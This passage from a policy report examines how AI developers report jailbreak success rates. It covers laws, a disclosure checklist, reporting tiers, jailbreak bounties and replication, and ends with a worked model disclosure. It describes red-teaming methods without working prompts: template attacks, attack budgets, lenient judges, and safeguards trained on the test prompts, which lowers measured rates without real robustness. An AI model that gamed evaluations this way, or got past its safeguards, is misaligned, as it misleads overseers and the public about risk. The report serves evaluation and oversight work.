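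| EU code of practice | Yes, as evidence about risks and safeguards, but in no set form | The EU's AI Office | By release, with a short delay allowed in some cases | A summary at most |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | The public | Before or at release, from January 2027 | Yes, with redactions |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this. Anthropic links to its compliance framework from the card for Fable 5.1.

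Under SB 53, the developer's framework largely determines what the public learns. If the framework relies on jailbreak tests, the developer has to summarise their results, but it can choose the unit, the attack budget and the judge. A sentence such as "automated attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time" could satisfy this requirement.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. In principle, the prohibition could cover a success rate presented in a way that hides a serious weakness. Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

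The EU's rules call for more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. To follow it, they must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking.

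A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a "model report" for each such model. Reed and colleagues use that name for public system cards, but in the code it means a document for the regulator. The developer must describe its evaluations, their results and its safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a jailbreak test, an official could use those samples to check whether the requests were really harmful and whether the judge had scored the responses sensibly, but five samples are far too few to estimate the judge's error rates.

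The public may see none of this, because under the code developers need to publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material from it. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anyone allowed to see those records would have had much of what they needed to interpret a jailbreak success rate. The amended act follows California's law much more closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not require developers to report anything.

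## What should a safety case disclose before release?

No law specifies which details must accompany a published jailbreak success rate, so a disclosure list has to start from the ways an accurate rate can mislead readers.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The claim the rate supports and the threshold for it, both fixed before the test | A developer who chooses the threshold afterwards can always pass |
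| The exact system tested, its settings and any changes since | A rate for one configuration may not hold for another |
| The source of the requests and the number in each domain | Answering a harmless request isn't a safety failure |
| The types of attack, and whether the developer trained the safeguards against them | A model can learn to withstand one set of attacks and stay open to others |
| The attack budget, with a curve of success within K attempts | An attacker can keep trying after the test stops |
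| The judge and its error rates | A judge that misses successes makes a model look safer |
| Raw counts, with intervals | Readers can't recover the counts from a percentage |
| Baselines, including plain requests and the same attacks without safeguards | Weak attacks and strong safeguards can give the same low rate |
| Jailbreaks found and fixed, with the results of retests | A fix may stop one prompt and leave close variations working |
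| Who tested, with what access and for how long | A short search with little access can easily miss a jailbreak |

The threshold needs a unit as well as a number. In the worked example, a developer that promised a rate "below 1%" would pass if it counted attempts (0.5%) but fail if it counted requests (3%).

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three companies' reports. Under one of its 28 criteria, the developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. In an example of a good answer, an invented company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that red-teamers get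 past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The company may still change its mind after the test, but it must disclose that it has done so.

Another criterion is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since some teams have had only hours or days. A success rate reported the night before a launch is unlikely to have influenced the decision to launch.

Developers should also say how closely the safeguards' training data resembled the test prompts. Training on the test prompts themselves is the worst case, but training on other prompts from the same attacking program can also lower the jailbreak success rate without making the model much harder to jailbreak in other ways.

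Raw counts let readers check a developer's calculation, and a log of every attempt would also let them calculate the success rate in other ways. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. These problems are hard to correct later without very detailed records. For their own case study, Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. A developer could publish a useful log without including any dangerous text. The log for the worked example would have 2,000 rows, each with a request number, a domain, a template number and the judge's verdict. Anyone could use it to calculate every rate the test can yield, from 0.3% to 15%.

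### Where the proposals differ

The proposal closest to this list is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

- test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the share of harmless prompts blocked;
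- report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do;
- assess the safeguards in each major configuration on offer, instead of once per model;
- specify how the requirements get stricter as uplift grows within a capability tier;
- report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates;
- introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable;
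- add other oversight wherever those researchers get a model with fewer restrictions.

Jailbreak success rates fall directly under the recommendation on getting past safeguards. The recommendation on uplift matters for the threshold, which should be lower the more a model helps successful attackers.

The report also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of result to show whether a deployment's protections are adequate against different attackers. These levels would be easier to use than ten separate disclosures, but they could hide weak protection in one domain, just as the overall 3% in the worked example hides the 15% for chemistry.

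Chouldechova and colleagues also address success rates directly, and their advice applies to any domain. They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only rates that estimate comparable probabilities, check that complying with the requests would be harmful, and report the judge's performance for each system and attack. They focus on fair comparison, so they don't cover release thresholds or retests after a fix.

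Under UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first turns a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement that states what the safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers the developer has in mind. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and argues that all this is sufficient. A jailbreak success rate is one kind of evidence. The summary of the principles doesn't specify how low the rate should be, so the developer has to derive that from the requirement.

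STREAM needs extending to cover jailbreak tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. Many of its criteria carry over unchanged, including the number of test items, the exact model version, and confidence intervals. STREAM also covers which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to get past them. That effort is only a way to reach the model's knowledge in an ability test, but in a jailbreak test it is the attack budget, so the safety case needs to show the full curve of success rate against budget.

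Other STREAM criteria need to be adapted for jailbreak tests. STREAM's main baseline is the score of human experts, which has no obvious equivalent in a jailbreak test, so a developer would instead use plain requests and the system without safeguards as baselines. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative results, because a single dangerous answer can matter a great deal. For jailbreaks, the maximum is the success rate of the best attack. In the worked example, the average template worked on 0.5% of requests and the best on 2%.

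STREAM's standard for automated judges is too lenient for this purpose, because a developer can get full credit without validating its judge if it briefly explains why not. Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendation is better suited to a success rate near zero, where a judge's mistakes can outnumber the real successes.

Under STREAM, a detail counts only if it appears in the model report, even if the developer has published it elsewhere. That rule would help readers of jailbreak results, who may otherwise have to combine an announcement, a system card and a product page to find out which system the developer tested.

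### Who should see what?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information by audience. The public can see the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, can also see detailed methods and threat models. Only the people who need to act on specific vulnerabilities can see them until the developer has fixed them or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed.

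The brief covers red-teaming as well as ability tests, but doesn't say how to calculate or report a success rate. Applied to the disclosure list, its approach would give roughly this division:

| Subject | Public | Governments and independent evaluators only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Number, domains, source and a redacted example | Full text of sensitive requests |
| Attacks | Broad types, number and budget | Working prompts |
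| Responses | Counts, verdicts and the judge's error rates | Harmful answers |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how many harmless requests they blocked | Detailed weak points |
| Jailbreaks found | Number, severity and time to fix | How each one works |

The Forum would make some disclosures depend on the result. Its brief advises against publishing a finding that a particular model has a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Withholding it protects the public while the weakness exists, but readers will then see more good results than bad ones. A developer can reduce this bias by promising before the test to publish the rate, whatever it is, once any weakness has been fixed.

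A developer that finds a jailbreak before release should usually be able to fix the weakness, retest the system and publish the success rates from before and after the fix at launch, because the public can't yet use the model. It would need to wait longer to publish them only if the same jailbreak also works on models already in use.

The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. The same reasoning applies to a claim that attackers can't get past the safeguards.

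FAR.AI's leaderboard report shows that a redacted document can still be informative. Timm and colleagues left out operational details of successful jailbreaks but published their counts, test dates, intervals, judge error rates and full instructions to labellers. They also disclosed that some models had a lower limit on the length of their answers, which may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses. The AI companies received the full version before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

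When a developer withholds a detail, readers need assurance from someone who has seen it. McCaslin and colleagues let a company omit sensitive information without losing credit if an independent party receives it and provides a statement for the model report. A statement that the party reran the prompts and obtained a similar rate gives readers much more assurance than a statement that it received them. SecureBio, which tests models before release, says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions and doesn't let developers redact unfavourable findings.

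### Jailbreaks that outsiders report

A developer's list of jailbreaks found and fixed also depends on what outsiders can report and discuss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prevents participants from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

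Under such rules, an outsider who knows that a published list is incomplete may not be allowed to say so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages. Developers could act now by accepting reports all year, publishing their severity criteria, sharing jailbreak data with each other and narrowing their non-disclosure agreements. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies.

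Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them, alert every affected company and coordinate publication. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long developers took to fix them.

Statistics on how often jailbreaks are reported and how long they take to fix would fill a gap in most safety cases. Report frequency is hard to compare between companies, because one that pays well for jailbreaks may receive more reports than one with weaker safeguards and no bounty. The time to fix a jailbreak is easier to compare, provided that every company measures it from receipt of the report to a successful retest.

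### Objections

Disclosure can give attackers some help. They can use a breakdown by domain to see where a model is weakest, and a success curve to judge how long to persist. But an attacker can learn much of this by trying attacks, and the developer can delay disclosure until it has fixed the weakness. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. According to UK AISI, it makes an exception for sensitive datasets and insights about jailbreaks.

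Security also doesn't seem to explain all the secrecy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that methods and results were often very opaque, and judged that fear of spreading dangerous information probably wasn't the only reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also worry that a written record of risks could help somebody sue them.

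A published test can also become training material. To detect this, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares results on them with results on the rest. Suppose attacks succeed on 1 of 100 requests that the developer has seen and on 9 of 100 that it hasn't. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large would appear by chance in only about 2% of tests (own calculation), so the developer has probably trained on the requests it saw, or on similar ones.

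SecureBio also reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't optimise for particular tasks. This conflicts with publishing a log of every attempt. The best compromise is probably to publish the log for requests the developer already has, but only totals by domain for an outside evaluator's private set. Other evaluators could still see the log for the private set.

Most items on the list add little to the cost of a test. The developer already knows how many requests it used and which safeguards were on, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Validating the judge costs more. If two specialists each read 310 responses at six minutes per response, they need 62 hours, or about $6,200 at $100 an hour (own calculation). That is far less than the roughly $1 million of computing in OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks, but it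 could burden a small developer. France's AI evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results matter for the decision. For a safety case that relies on a low success rate, the successful jailbreaks that the judge missed should be among the most important results.

The hardest objection to answer is that reported success rates can give false precision. Readers may take "3%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 6.4%" as a measure of the risk, although the interval doesn't account for new types of attack or the judge's mistakes. A long list of disclosures can also make a poor test look authoritative, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their whole standard when its tests are badly flawed.

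A safety case should state beside each jailbreak success rate what the rate can't support. Omitting the rate would be a worse remedy, because claims in words are even harder to check. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing reporting practices that apply this principle by separating what a test evaluates from what its findings can establish. For example, a test of ten fixed templates evaluates the safeguards but can't establish how they would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

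### What replication can check

All these disclosures rely on the developer's honesty and competence. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, which more detailed company reports would not necessarily have exposed. An independent evaluator who reruns a jailbreak test can check whether the reported results are real and whether the system on sale behaves like the one in the report. They can also read the sensitive requests and raw responses, and may notice that a request is harmless or that the judge keeps missing one kind of answer.

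A replication is more useful if it tests the same claim with the same budget but uses new requests, different attacks and a different judge, because an exact repeat would miss whatever the developer's test missed. If the success rate then rises from 3% to 30%, the original figure depended on the developer's choice of requests, attacks or judge.

Small differences are much less informative. If a first test produced 6 successes on 200 requests, a second team testing 200 new requests of the same kind would need either no successes or at least 15 for the usual significance test to show a difference at the 5% level (own calculation). A replication of this size could therefore detect a large error in the reported success rate but not a slight understatement.

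Evaluators also need enough access. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It says publicly if its access was insufficient, and it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. Without the final version, an evaluator can't confirm that the published rate applies to the product, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

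### The 0.5% in full

The text below could replace "automated attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time". It uses data from the worked example, except for the details in italics, which are invented to complete the text. The intervals were calculated for this report.

> Within ten attempts, automated attacks got harmful help on 6 of 200 requests (3%, 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%). All six concerned chemical weapons, where the rate was 6 of 40 (15%, interval 7% to 29%). In each of the other four domains it was 0 of 40 (interval 0% to 9%). Counted by attempt, the rate was 10 of 2,000 (0.5%).
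>
> *The claim was that people using fixed jailbreak templates would rarely get help with weapons or cyberattacks. Before the test, the developer told an outside evaluator that it would release the model only if the upper end of the interval was below 10% in every domain. Chemistry failed, so the developer delayed the release and retrained a filter.*
>
> *The first test ran from 2 to 6 March on version 4 of the model, through the public API, with refusal training and all filters on and account bans off. Outside specialists wrote the requests.* The attacks were ten fixed templates, each tried once on every request. *The safeguards' training data included prompts similar to four of them.* The best template worked on 4 requests. *Success was 0% within one attempt, 2.5% within five* and 3% within ten. *There were no adaptive attacks.*
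>
> *A language model judged the responses. Two specialists read all 10 that it had counted as successes and a random 300 of the others. They confirmed seven, covering all six requests, and found one missed success, on one of the same six. The estimated share of successful attempts is therefore 0.7% (interval 0.4% to 2%). The judge's false-positive rate was about 0.2%. Its false-negative rate was about 49%, but this rests on a single miss and could be anywhere from 13% to 83%.*
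>
> *Plain requests succeeded on 5 of 200 within ten attempts. The same attacks succeeded on 120 of 200 without safeguards and on 12 of 200 against the previous model. Existing tools could find four of the six harmful answers.*
>
> *After the fix, the original templates failed on all 200 requests. Outside testers then tried ten new templates on 200 new chemical requests and succeeded on 2 (1%, interval 0.3% to 3.6%). Specialists read all 2,000 responses, because the judge had missed successes in the first test. The share of harmless chemistry questions that the filters blocked rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. The developer has not changed the system since.*
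>
> *The developer's staff ran the first test. Four outside testers spent three weeks on the second and could see the filters' scores. The outside evaluator holds the working prompts and the full requests, has rerun a sample of both tests on the release version, and states that nothing withheld would change these results.*
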